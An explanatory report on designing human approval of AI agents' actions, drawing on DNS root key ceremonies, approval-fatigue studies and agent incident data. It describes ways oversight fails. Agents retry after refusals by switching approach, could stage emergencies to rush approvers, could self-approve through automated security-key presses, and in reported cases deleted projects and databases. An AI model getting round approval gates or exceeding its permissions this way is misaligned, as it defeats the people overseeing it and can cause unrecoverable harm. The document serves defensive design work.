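1. The team opens the safes and checks the serial numbers on the tamper-evident bags that hold the equipment.
2. The administrator starts the laptop, which has no network connection, from a published copy of its operating system.
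3. Three crypto officers take out their cards, and the team uses them to activate the HSM.
4. The people in the room check that the digest of the request matches the one from Verisign.
5. The HSM signs the working keys.
6. The team shuts down the HSM, seals the equipment in new bags and locks the safes.

IANA publishes the script that the administrator follows and later posts a copy with notes made during the ceremony. Three cameras record the room, an outside auditor checks the process, and anyone can watch the live broadcast. The PIN for the smart cards is also public. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets it to 11223344 for every card. Nobody can forget the PIN, but it adds no security, so the cards are safe only because they stay locked away.

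The signing itself was quick. Judging by the times in the log file names, it began two hours after the scheduled start, and the team started all four signing runs within 16 minutes. The team also destroyed two old HSMs in which a copy of the key might have survived.

There were four runs because IANA was about to replace the master key for only the second time. One produced signatures for moving to the new key, two produced signatures for backing out, and the fourth extended the existing arrangement. If the new key had cut off large numbers of users, Verisign could have returned to the old one without waiting for three keyholders to fly to California.

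IANA first published the new key in January 2025 so that resolvers could learn to trust it, and ICANN reported in July 2026 that more than 95% of the resolvers sending data had done so. The root zone switched to the new key on 11 October. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, relays ICANN's 15 October announcement that the change had gone as planned. ICANN was still assessing reports that the change had affected some systems. It plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

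### What carries over to an agent's request

Most of these steps also work when an agent has asked for the action, but some need changes.

| Part of the ceremony | What it guards against | If an agent made the request |
|---|---|---|
| Separate safes for the HSM and the cards | One person getting everything needed to use the key | Keep it for master keys |
| Numbered, sealed bags | Someone swapping or altering equipment between ceremonies | Keep it |
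| Laptop with no network connection | Malware changing what the HSM signs | Keep it, since this also shuts out the agent |
| Comparing digests | Someone substituting a different request | Get the digest from a source the agent cannot alter |
| Published script | Skipped or improvised steps | People write it, and the agent cannot edit it |
| Cameras and logs | Hidden misconduct and later disputes | Keep them, but restrict who sees secret material |
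| Outside keyholders | Collusion among the operator's staff | Use a board member or an outside auditor |

The root ceremony's largest gap as a model for agents is that nobody there has to decide whether the request is a good idea. Verisign needs new signatures every quarter, and its request always has the same form. Agents request different actions for different reasons, so a script for authorizing those actions needs a step in which a person explains why the organization wants the action and the keyholders can refuse.

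The agent also has to stay out of the room. A phone on the table or note-taking software could let it follow the discussion and perhaps influence it. A printed script and a rule against personal devices avoid this with little effort.

### A shorter ceremony for moving model weights

Suppose an AI company wants to run a model at a new data centre. Software in the secure store writes an encrypted copy of the weights to a drive, and the key that decrypts it stays in an HSM at the old site. Two couriers take the drive to the new site, where two employees check the seal and the digest of the contents. The company holds the key ceremony only after the couriers return with a signed sheet that confirms the check and gives the digest of the new HSM's public key.

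A key ceremony needs four people: an administrator to read the script and run the equipment, a witness to record times and any departures from the script, and two keyholders who report to different managers.

| Minutes | Step | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Leave devices outside, check identities, start the camera | Everyone |
| 10–20 | Compare the seals on the HSM and laptop with the last record | Witness |
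| 20–35 | Hear why the new site needs the model, then check the model, drive and destination against the couriers' sheet and their own notes | Keyholders |
| 35–45 | Activate the HSM, which encrypts the drive's key so that only the new site's HSM can open it | Keyholders |
| 45–60 | Shut down and reseal the equipment, then sign the log | Administrator and witness |

The order matters because a stolen drive is useless without its key. If the drive disappears on the way, the company cancels the ceremony and destroys the key. Similarly, if IANA loses track of any copy of a new master key while distributing it to its sites, it treats the key as compromised and never uses it.

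The move takes an estimated 20 hours of staff time, or $2,000 at $100 an hour: four hours for the one-hour session in the room, three for preparation, one for the employees at the new site and twelve for the couriers. An ordinary two-person approval, at about $150 in the earlier cost example, gives much of the same protection. The ceremony can catch a lost or swapped drive and leaves a record that an auditor can check, so the extra expense is reasonable for opening a new site but would be excessive for every copy.

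Other suitable actions include creating a root key and replacing keyholders. As a rule of thumb, a ceremony suits an action that happens no more than about once a month and can wait a week. Payments, software releases and wider access for a single task are too frequent. At eight hours of staff time each, daily ceremonies would take as much time as a full-time job, and the people attending would soon stop paying attention. Cancelling a stolen credential or fixing a flaw that attackers are already using is too urgent to wait for a ceremony. Stopping an agent should never need one.

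### The safe that would not open

IANA was due to hold its fortieth ceremony on 12 February 2020. APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), an account by one of the keyholders, describes how technicians came beforehand to replace both safes' locks, which the manufacturer was discontinuing. They replaced the first lock, but the old lock on the second safe failed and would not open.

A locksmith expected to drill through the safe in a few hours. The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* (2020) reported that the drilling took 20 hours, while staff guarded the room in shifts. The ceremony needed three keyholders. The keyholders had planned to stay for two days at most, but three were able to change their travel plans, and the team finished on the evening of Saturday 15 February.

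In *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*, Davies (2020) told participants that IANA might move the ceremony to Virginia. But each site has its own crypto officers, so a move would have required assembling different people. A second site protects against a fire or a broken safe only if enough keyholders can reach it.

The delay did no harm to users because IANA signs well ahead. If IANA discovers at a ceremony that the master key is lost, Verisign still has at least 33 days of signatures. An organization that runs agents can likewise request approval well before it needs it.

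In a presentation that June, IANA (2020) also promised more openness about routine maintenance of its equipment. When staff serviced both safes in Virginia in April 2026, they followed scripts and filmed the work, and IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) includes the scripts and footage. This precaution is sensible because a technician alone with an open safe could do more damage than most people at a ceremony.

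### When the keyholders could not travel

Two months later the pandemic stopped keyholders from travelling. IANA considered holding the next ceremony as planned, holding it with only US-based keyholders, or having staff stand in for the keyholders. The last resort, according to Domain Incite, was to stop signing the root zone.

IANA chose the staff-only ceremony. Four keyholders wrapped their deposit-box keys in opaque material, sealed them in tamper-evident bags and sent them to different staff members. The keyholders then watched the ceremony online, where they could see whether the bags were still intact and object through a private chat.

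According to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 41* (2020), the team signed keys for three quarters instead of one on 23 April. ICANN's *SKR 2020-Q4 Has been Transmitted to Verisign* (2020) shows that IANA released the second set at about the usual time and held back the third for another three months. Nobody had to travel for the later quarters, and Verisign never held more signatures than it needed.

Some engineers objected to the plan. Myasoedov (2020) wrote on a mailing list for DNS operators that using the credentials without the keyholders present would "shatter confidence" in the system. Davies (2020) replied in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* that confidence did not depend on keyholders alone, because anyone could watch the process and an outside firm audited it.

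Both had a point. A keyholder watching a video can notice and report misconduct but can't take the key back, so for those few hours the arrangement could no longer prevent dishonest staff from acting.

### Lost tokens and keyholders who leave

Keyholders change more often than most plans allow for. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* lists seven replacements between November 2023 and November 2025. That is a third of the 21 posts, which comprise seven crypto officers at each of two sites and seven people who hold recovery shares. IANA makes these changes during ceremonies, so the same witnesses and cameras cover them.

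The recovery shares are for rebuilding the key if every HSM fails. Both sites hold encrypted backups of the master key, and five of the seven recovery holders must combine their shares to decrypt one. Holders may go years without using their shares, so IANA asks each of them to prove once a year that they still have theirs. Its policy calls for a recovery procedure once two shares are permanently lost, which leaves the five needed to decrypt a backup and no spares.

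A company can adopt similar rules for approval devices. Anyone should be able to report a device lost and have it cancelled at once, but the remaining keyholders should approve the replacement in person, as they would any new device. If one help-desk worker can issue replacements, anyone who fools that worker three times can satisfy a 3-of-7 rule alone.

When a keyholder leaves, the company should cancel their device that day, even if it has not chosen a successor. A 3-of-7 rule still works with four keyholders gone, but it is better to hold a replacement ceremony after the first or second leaves. Each keyholder can also keep a registered spare device in a sealed bag at a different address, with the seal checked once a year.

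### Emergency access

Even for nuclear weapons, the US Air Force's *DAFI 91-101* (2020) allows people to depart from the two-person rule in an emergency that immediately threatens their safety or the security of a weapon. They must report the departure to the base's weapons safety office. War plan exercises do not count as emergencies under the instruction.

Excluding exercises from the emergency exception is wise, because crews that could drop the rule in a hectic drill would learn to drop it whenever they were under pressure. For the same reason, a launch deadline or an impatient customer should not count as an emergency. An agent's own report of an emergency should not trigger the exception either, since agents and attackers can stage emergencies to rush approvers.

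IANA's master key formally requires three outside keyholders, but the *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) lets IANA's own staff act without them in an emergency if management agrees. If the keyholders are unavailable and the signatures are about to expire, staff may film themselves drilling open the deposit boxes. If neither site is usable, they may create a temporary master key elsewhere and publish it.

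The normal rule is still useful because drilling is slow, loud and visible on camera, and an AI agent can't do it. A new master key would also be obvious to every DNS operator in the world. But many companies keep their emergency access in software, as an administrator account that bypasses the approval gate. An agent or a thief who finds the password can use it unnoticed.

An attacker will use the easiest route. Suppose, for illustration, that an attempt on the normal route succeeds once in 10,000 tries and an attempt on the emergency account succeeds once in 50. An attacker who tries each once succeeds about 2.01% of the time. Making the normal route ten times harder to break reduces this only to about 2.001%, while making the emergency account ten times harder to break reduces it to about 0.21%. A company that has just bought seven hardware devices to protect its normal route should therefore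 review its emergency password next.

The following rules for emergency access are judgements:

- **Who may use it:** two named people on call, or one if the second can't be reached within a few minutes. Their emergency devices stay in a sealed container that sets off an alarm when someone opens it.
- **What it may do:** contain the damage and restore service, for an hour at a time. It should not allow anyone to export model weights, delete logs or backups, or change the list of approvers.
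- **How the company records it:** every keyholder gets an alert at once, and the log goes to a system that the people using the access cannot edit.
- **Who reviews it:** someone who was not involved, by the next working day. The company then replaces the credentials and checks that nothing stayed open.

If a company uses emergency access every week, its normal authorization process is too slow and needs fixing. The company should also rehearse emergency access on a copy of the system, with separate credentials, so that drills never open the live system.

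### When nobody answers

If nobody answers a request, the agent should not go ahead, and the request should lapse after a set time. If silence counted as consent, an agent could get anything approved by asking while the keyholders were asleep.

A request should not wait indefinitely. An approver who returns from holiday to forty old requests may approve an action that no longer makes sense. The limits below are starting points for a company to adjust.

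| Request | Lapses after | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| Wider access for one task | One hour | The agent keeps its current access |
| Payment to a new payee | The end of the next working day | The invoice stays unpaid and the accounts team gets a notice |
| Change to a machine's safety limits | The end of the shift | The old limits stay in force |
| Moving model weights | The end of the backup day | The existing sites carry on |

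Before a request expires, the system itself can choose another qualified keyholder and pass the request on. If the request expires, the agent has to submit a new one with current details, and the screen should show that an earlier one went unanswered. Otherwise the agent could keep asking until it reached someone in a hurry.

Waiting does harm when the situation gets worse by itself, for example when a certificate is about to expire and take down a website. The company should prepare for this before anyone has to decide. IANA signed the keys for October in mid-August, and one of its four sets of signatures would have kept the old arrangement going if the master key change had to wait. An agent's request can include a similar fallback, such as a one-week extension of the current certificate, that the keyholders approve in advance and that takes effect if nobody answers.

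## Approval fatigue and how to measure it

When an agent keeps asking for permission, people start to approve requests without reading them. In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, testers refused only about one in seven dangerous commands mixed in with routine coding prompts. Experts disagree about whether people would do as badly with a few serious requests a week. An organization can measure its own approvers' performance by planting harmless test requests.

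### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with Claude Code in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

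The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, an AI model that reviews an agent's actions before they run, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers who met the command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, but those who had answered 50 or more prompts refused it about 5% of the time. The automated check did equally well at any point in a session.

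Anthropic's figures also show how far the two overlapped:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused only 6 (5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the check allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. The commands that the check missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too. Adding the testers as a second layer after the check would have raised the number of dangerous commands stopped from 937 to 943.

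The experiment has several limits. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a bad command could not harm their work, and someone whose own database was at risk might read more carefully. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% comes from comparing different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been fast clickers from the start. Fatigue also explains only some of the approvals, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the results to explain why it was making the automated check the default.

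Data from real use are consistent with the experiment but are weaker evidence. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions with the automated check. Users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

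The automated check did somewhat worse in an earlier test on real mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes 52 cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The check missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user's request to "clean up" a code change does not authorize an agent to overwrite the project's history.

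### Approval habits in everyday work

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts. Most commands are safe and a perfect reviewer would approve them too, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of Claude's plans, perhaps because they see a plan before the work starts and it describes the whole task, while a prompt to run one command interrupts them when they want the task finished.

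Reviewers also seem to become less thorough as they gain experience with agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who reviewed code from AI agents on public projects in 2025. They approved 27.9% of the changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of code written by humans fell in the same projects, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. The agents may have improved over those months, which would justify some of the extra approvals, but the study had no measure of code quality to test this.

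Knowing about the risks does not seem to stop people from approving agents' actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers on how often they did this. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often did so for at least one type of action, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported more approvals without close review for six of the seven types of action.

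These are self-reports from a single survey, and people who answer frankly may admit to both awareness and carelessness. Still, the survey gives little support to the idea that telling approvers about past disasters will make them careful. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% still often approved some type of action without close review. But those who inspected line-by-line comparisons of the old and new code approved several risky types of action more carefully, perhaps because they had something concrete to read.

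Researchers had already studied the same problem in browser security warnings. In 2013 Akhawe and Felt reported on 25 million warnings. Chrome users clicked through 70% of those about a site's security certificate, but Firefox users clicked through only 33%, which suggests that a warning's design strongly affects whether people heed it. Browser makers have since redesigned their warnings, so these percentages are out of date. In a 2015 brain-scanning study, Anderson and colleagues found that the brain's visual response to a warning dropped sharply the second time people saw it, and dropped less if the warning's appearance kept changing.

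### Whether people should be the check at all

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, thinks people are too inconsistent to approve AI agents' actions repeatedly. He told The Register in June 2026 that approvers start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job", according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*. He compared them to hospital nurses, who respond to every alarm on their first day but become less diligent after weeks of false alarms. Amazon instead limits each agent's permissions to its task and records which employee the agent is working for. That employee is responsible for any outage the agent causes, even if nobody approved the action.

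Holding someone responsible afterwards works well for an outage that engineers can repair, but it can't recover model weights an agent has already sent to a stranger.

Amazon itself still uses human reviewers for some changes. Its retail website had four serious incidents in one week, and *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reported in March that an AI agent had taken bad advice from an old internal wiki. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, Amazon responded by having senior engineers review changes made with AI. Anthropic also still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even though its automated check is now the default for many customers.

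These recommendations assume that people do better when requests are rare, serious and well presented. Some evidence supports this. Even with the plainest screen, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 45% of harmful requests, about three times the rate in Anthropic's trial. But those volunteers had nothing to do except judge requests, and half of the requests they saw were harmful.

Reducing the number of requests may not help people catch more of an agent's excesses. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. People who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. When a model handled eight of the safe actions and asked about the other ten, people blocked 53.9% and saved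 about 22 seconds. The decisions took only about two minutes in all, so neither group had time to tire. A user might also welcome some of the seven actions, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight.

People miss a target more often when it seldom appears, a pattern psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which cutting the share of bags that contained a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. An approver who gets five requests a week may never be tired, but may still fail to recognize the first harmful request after two years of legitimate ones.

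The share of requests that are harmful therefore matters as well as the total number, and an automated check can raise that share. Suppose agents attempt 10,000 actions in a week, of which 10 are harmful. If the check flags 89% of the harmful actions and 0.4% of the harmless ones, a person who reviews only the flagged actions sees about 49, of which nearly 9 are harmful. The share has risen from 1 in 1,000 to almost 1 in 5. The two rates come from different Anthropic tests, so the result is only an illustration. On average, one harmful action a week would also pass the check unseen, so the most dangerous actions should go to a person even when the check does not flag them.

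### Whether a touch or a walk makes people more careful

No published study appears to have measured whether touching a device or walking to a room makes an approver more attentive. Research on other ways of adding effort is discouraging. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, note that making people wait before answering did not remove the low-prevalence effect. Showing searchers which parts of the image they had not yet viewed did not help either. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that one team tried, including slower responses and two people searching together. Only a burst of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and it also caused more false alarms.

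*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a recent trial in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI system that grew steadily less reliable. In the last block, when the system was always wrong, physicians who had to form their own opinion before seeing its answer were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw its answer first. The trial was small and covered a single skill, but it suggests that adding a step may not make people think harder.

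None of these tasks involved getting up from a desk, so they don't settle the question. A walk might help by taking the approver away from the work they were hurrying to finish. But touching a security key can easily become a habit, especially for someone who already does it twenty times a day to log in, without reading anything. A separate device used only for approvals may avoid this, although that is a judgement.

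Until someone measures the effect, an organization should assume that requiring a physical act does not raise the catch rate. The requirement is still worthwhile for serious actions because it stops an agent from approving its own requests. It also gives managers a reason to send fewer requests if an employee has to walk down the corridor for each one.

A large organization could run the missing experiment. It would randomly assign harmless planted requests to require either a click or a touch for approval, with the same screen for both, and compare how often people refuse. It would need about 120 planted requests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the refusal rate from 70% to 85%. Several companies could pool their results to reach that number sooner.

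### Give each approver a budget

A request budget limits how many decisions one person makes in a week. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) uses a simulation to show why more review can make a system less safe. The simulated reviewer is fully reliable for the first 25 requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. The 45th request has a 60% chance of proper review, and the 65th has a 20% chance. On a set of mostly difficult actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through when this reviewer was sent every action, compared with 42% when the reviewer was sent 64% of the actions and the rest were allowed automatically.

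The decline is an assumption, so the simulation can't show where the limit is for real people, and nobody has measured it. A limit of 20 requests per person per week seems a reasonable place to start. That is far below the 50 prompts in one session after which Anthropic's testers did worst, and at two minutes per request it would take each person 40 minutes a week.

An organization can set up the budget in six steps:

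1. Count the requests that each approver received last month, from all systems together.
2. Set a weekly limit for each person, and keep part of it free for actions that need two people.
3. Move the most common harmless requests to automated checks until the rest fit within the limit.
4. Merge requests that differ only in a detail, and mark any that differ from the others in some other way.
5. After a refusal, hold further attempts at the same result until someone has looked into the reason.
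6. Rotate the work among qualified people, so that nobody handles most of one agent's requests.

With five approvers, the limit allows 100 requests a week. If the agents attempt 10,000 actions that need a decision in that week, automated checks have to settle 99% of them. If they can't, the organization can narrow what the agents may do or train more approvers. When one approver reaches the limit, the next request should go to a colleague or wait. It should never go through automatically, because an attacker could then flood approvers with requests to get one through without review.

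Attackers can also exploit a tired reviewer. In Turan's simulation, an attacker hid one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. The malicious action got through 40% of the time when the system sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, but never when it sent 26%. With about 100 harmless actions, the attack began to work at the 26% rate too. A separate limit on how many requests one agent can make would stop such a flood earlier.

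The fifth step matters because agents often look for another way after a refusal. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that after several refusals an agent switched approaches and carried on, and that they couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit they had tried to set. Claude Code returns to manual prompts after its automated check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. This leaves the decisions to a person just when the agent is most persistent. For serious actions, it would be safer to pause the agent and have someone review the whole session.

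Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, though they did not test it. In their data, approvals rose with the number of reviews a person had done rather than with the date, so sharing the work should at least slow the rise. Nobody knows whether a few weeks' rest restores a reviewer's attention. A newcomer may not recognize an unusual supplier, so only people who know the work should take a turn.

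If a budget allows too many approval prompts, approvers may turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* links 80 of its 290 reports about agents and files to users who had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

### What airports have learned from planted threats

Airports have tested their baggage screeners this way for years. Software adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, and the screener finds out straight afterwards that it was a test. Many countries require the system. Under European rules, many airports retrain screeners who score too low, and those screeners must pass a test before they return to work.

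*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of planted threat images. Earlier studies reported detection rates between 80% and 90%. Real threats appear in well below 1% of bags, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), so without planted images a screener might work for years without practice or feedback.

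High scores on planted images do not guarantee that screeners will find real weapons. In 2015, US undercover testers carried banned items through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. That result is not directly comparable to scores on planted images, because some testers hid items on their bodies rather than in bags. But planted images can also be too easy. When 51 screeners rated a sample, they judged that 34% looked artificial or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for threats added to loose items in a tray and 8% for those added to a bag.

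Unrealistic tests inflate an approver's detection score. If a third of the planted requests are obvious fakes that the approver always catches, and the approver catches 80% of the rest, the overall score is 87%.

Planted tests can also improve detection, but mainly of things that resemble them. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, students searching for a letter T among Ls found more of the rare real targets when the researchers added 50 planted ones. When there were two kinds of target, the benefit for each depended on how often that kind was planted. An approver tested only on false invoices may therefore get no better at spotting an agent that asks for too much access. In breast screening, planted cases did no better than having two people read each scan, so planting does not replace a second approver where one is needed.

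### How to plant a harmless request

Someone who is not an approver should write the tests, based on real incidents and near misses. The tests should cover several kinds of harm, such as a changed bank account, an overly broad permission and a file sent to the wrong person. Each test should reach the approver by the usual route and screen, and some should arrive late in the day.

A planted request must be harmless even if someone approves it. The approval gate keeps a list of planted requests that neither approvers nor agents can read, and it discards any approval of a request on the list. In case the gate fails, the request should also be harmless to carry out. A false payment, for example, can name an account the company owns, so that the money stays in the company. One person on the security team also needs access to the list, so that a refused test does not start a real investigation.

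Approvers should know that tests happen, but not when. After each test, they should immediately see the result and any detail they missed. If managers punish every miss, approvers may start refusing anything unusual, so the organization should also track how often they refuse legitimate requests. Planted requests count towards the weekly budget, because they take as much attention as real ones.

### How many tests are enough

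A perfect score on a few tests proves little. If an approver's true miss rate is *m*, the chance of catching all of *n* planted requests is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still consistent with a perfect score, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If an approver catches all 20 harmful requests in a test, the 95% upper confidence limit on their miss rate is 14%, so they could still miss about one harmful request in seven. Getting the limit below 5% takes about 60 test requests with no misses, or 93 with one miss.

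At one test a week, an approver would take more than a year to complete 60 tests, and their habits may have changed by then. At four a week, it would take 15 weeks. Five approvers each taking four tests a week would reach a combined 60 in three weeks, but the combined score may hide one person's problem. If four of them catch everything and the fifth misses a quarter, the team's miss rate is only 5%. The combined score is a good test of the screen and the workload, but judging one person requires that person's own results.

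The calculation assumes that real harmful requests are as easy to recognize as the planted ones, but an attacker who studies the company will try to make theirs harder to recognize.

### Signs that approvers have stopped reading

Planted tests take weeks to produce an answer, but an organization's logs can show earlier that something may be wrong.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
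| One person approves nearly everything | The requests were all good | That person's results on planted requests |
| Decisions take only a few seconds | The request was short and familiar | How long the details would take to read |
| Nobody asks questions or leaves comments | The screen already answers them | Whether approvers can explain a recent decision |
| Refusals become rarer later in a shift | Harmful requests came early | Planted requests at different times of day |

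The approval rate is the weakest of these signs. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the first 300 requests have about a three-in-four chance of including no harmful ones. A perfect approver would then approve all 300, as would someone who never reads them.

Decision time is more useful, provided it is measured from when the approver opens the request. In Yu and colleagues' data, the typical wait between a code change and its review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because the changes spent longer in a queue, while reviewers wrote fewer comments. An approver who opens a 120-word request and approves it in four seconds can't have read it, since most adults need about half a minute to read that many words. If several approvers do this, the organization should cut the number of requests before blaming the approvers.

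## How authority passes from the approver to the agent

When people receive more requests than they want to read, some approve without looking. Others avoid being asked by telling the agent to stop asking about a command, approving a whole day's work at once, or leaving their security key and PIN with an assistant. The check can disappear this way without anyone deciding to drop it. The log still records approvals, so a manager may still believe that a person authorizes every serious action.

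### Standing grants that widen

Users often have a sensible reason to grant an agent standing permission. When a coding agent asks to run the same tests for the tenth time, for example, the user may click "don't ask again". But that permission can cover far more than the user has in mind. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* shows a prompt in which OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, asked to replace one word in one file. The user chose not to be asked again about the editing command, which can also change other files.

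Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands without asking. About 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. Permission to run Python is almost as broad as permission to run anything, since a Python program can delete files, send data to a stranger or start other programs. The share of users with a shell rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. Sixty-two percent had at some time bypassed prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off.

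These figures cover one product, and they don't show how many of the broad rules applied on isolated test machines, where they may do little harm. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 22.4% of practitioners refused to give blanket permission and preferred to be asked each time.

With a standing grant, a person decides once, when giving the grant, instead of before each action. AWS therefore advises tying each grant to a specific command, resource or form of input, and never issuing one that covers every operation of a type. "Run this test script" is a much safer grant than "run Python", but only if the agent can't edit the script, since editing it would let the agent change what the grant allows.

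### One approval for a whole session

People also approve a period of time instead of a single action. If an agent acts every 20 seconds, one approval at the start of an eight-hour session covers 1,440 actions. A single physical touch can also authorize several actions. Owners can set some YubiKeys to accept further requests for 15 seconds after each touch, which is long enough for an agent to get several signatures.

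Users approve whole sessions more often as they gain experience. In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent work without manual approval in about 20% of them, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work before the agent stops) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concluded that experienced users had not necessarily given up oversight and were watching the work and stepping in when needed.

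That is a reasonable way to supervise work that someone can undo, but the interruptions are weak evidence that it protects against harm. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came from users who found Claude slow, stuck or excessive. Interrupting also takes time, and the agent that deleted PocketOS's database did so in nine seconds.

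### What happened after people switched prompts off

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents that damaged or leaked files or could have done so. The user's review was a factor in 105 of them, including the 80 already mentioned in which automatic approval was on. One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its delete protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

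Among the cases of actual harm or demonstrated attacks whose outcome the researchers could determine, 40% involved files or secrets that nobody could fully recover. But 80 out of 290 does not measure how risky automatic approval is, because people post about disasters and not about uneventful days. The reports also rarely had a single cause. The model's mistakes contributed to 168 of them, and weaknesses in the program that runs the agent's commands contributed to 218.

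### Rules written in advance

Having people set their rules calmly, before the agent starts work, seems sensible. Yan tested this in August 2026 as part of the simulated-day experiment described earlier. One group decided on every action, another had help from a model, and a third wrote rules in advance. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

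| | Person decides every action | Model allows some, person decides the rest | Person writes rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Actions outside the task that were blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval rate when asked about such an action | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent deciding | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

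The rules let through more actions outside the task than either alternative. After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked a share of these actions 20.1 percentage points lower than deciding on every action did (95% interval, 8.1 to 32.1 points). The rules' share was also 14.5 points lower than with the model's help, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

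Few of the failures came from careless "allow" rules. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The "ask" rules sent 199 of the unwanted actions to the participants, who approved 133. Only 15 other unwanted actions ran automatically. Choosing "ask" had felt cautious, but it postponed the decision until the agent was in the middle of a task and had a plausible request.

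The clearest example is private information, where 23 of 35 participants chose "ask" even though a "never" rule would have blocked every unwanted action of that kind without stopping anything the task needed. They couldn't have known this when they wrote the rule. But participants later approved 24 of 56 requests for actions they had said the agent should never take.

The experiment doesn't show why people with rules approved more of the requests they saw. They may have felt that a request had already passed some kind of check, but that is a guess. The day was simulated, with no real money or data at stake, and the four categories were coarse. Yan also added participants to the rules group after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar in the original random sample.

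An organization should therefore decide in advance which serious actions the agent can never take and which need approval from a particular person's device, rather than treat its staff's choice of "ask" as a limit. Yan suggests that software could detect repeated approvals for one recipient and propose a narrow rule for the user to confirm. That would suit routine messages to a colleague, but not payments or permissions.

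### Keys that someone else presses

People still want to delegate approval even when it requires a physical device. Many people leave a small security key plugged into their laptop all day. Anyone at the desk can then touch it, and if the key doesn't require a touch, an agent can use it whenever the laptop is on.

At least two engineers have automated the pressing of their own security keys, including one who wrote about it on Cisco's developer blog. Once a computer controls the press, an agent on that computer could trigger it to approve its own actions. The bank would not detect this, because the key is genuine and its signatures are valid. A fingerprint reader on the key makes such self-approval much harder, but a PIN typed on the laptop does not, since the agent can type it too.

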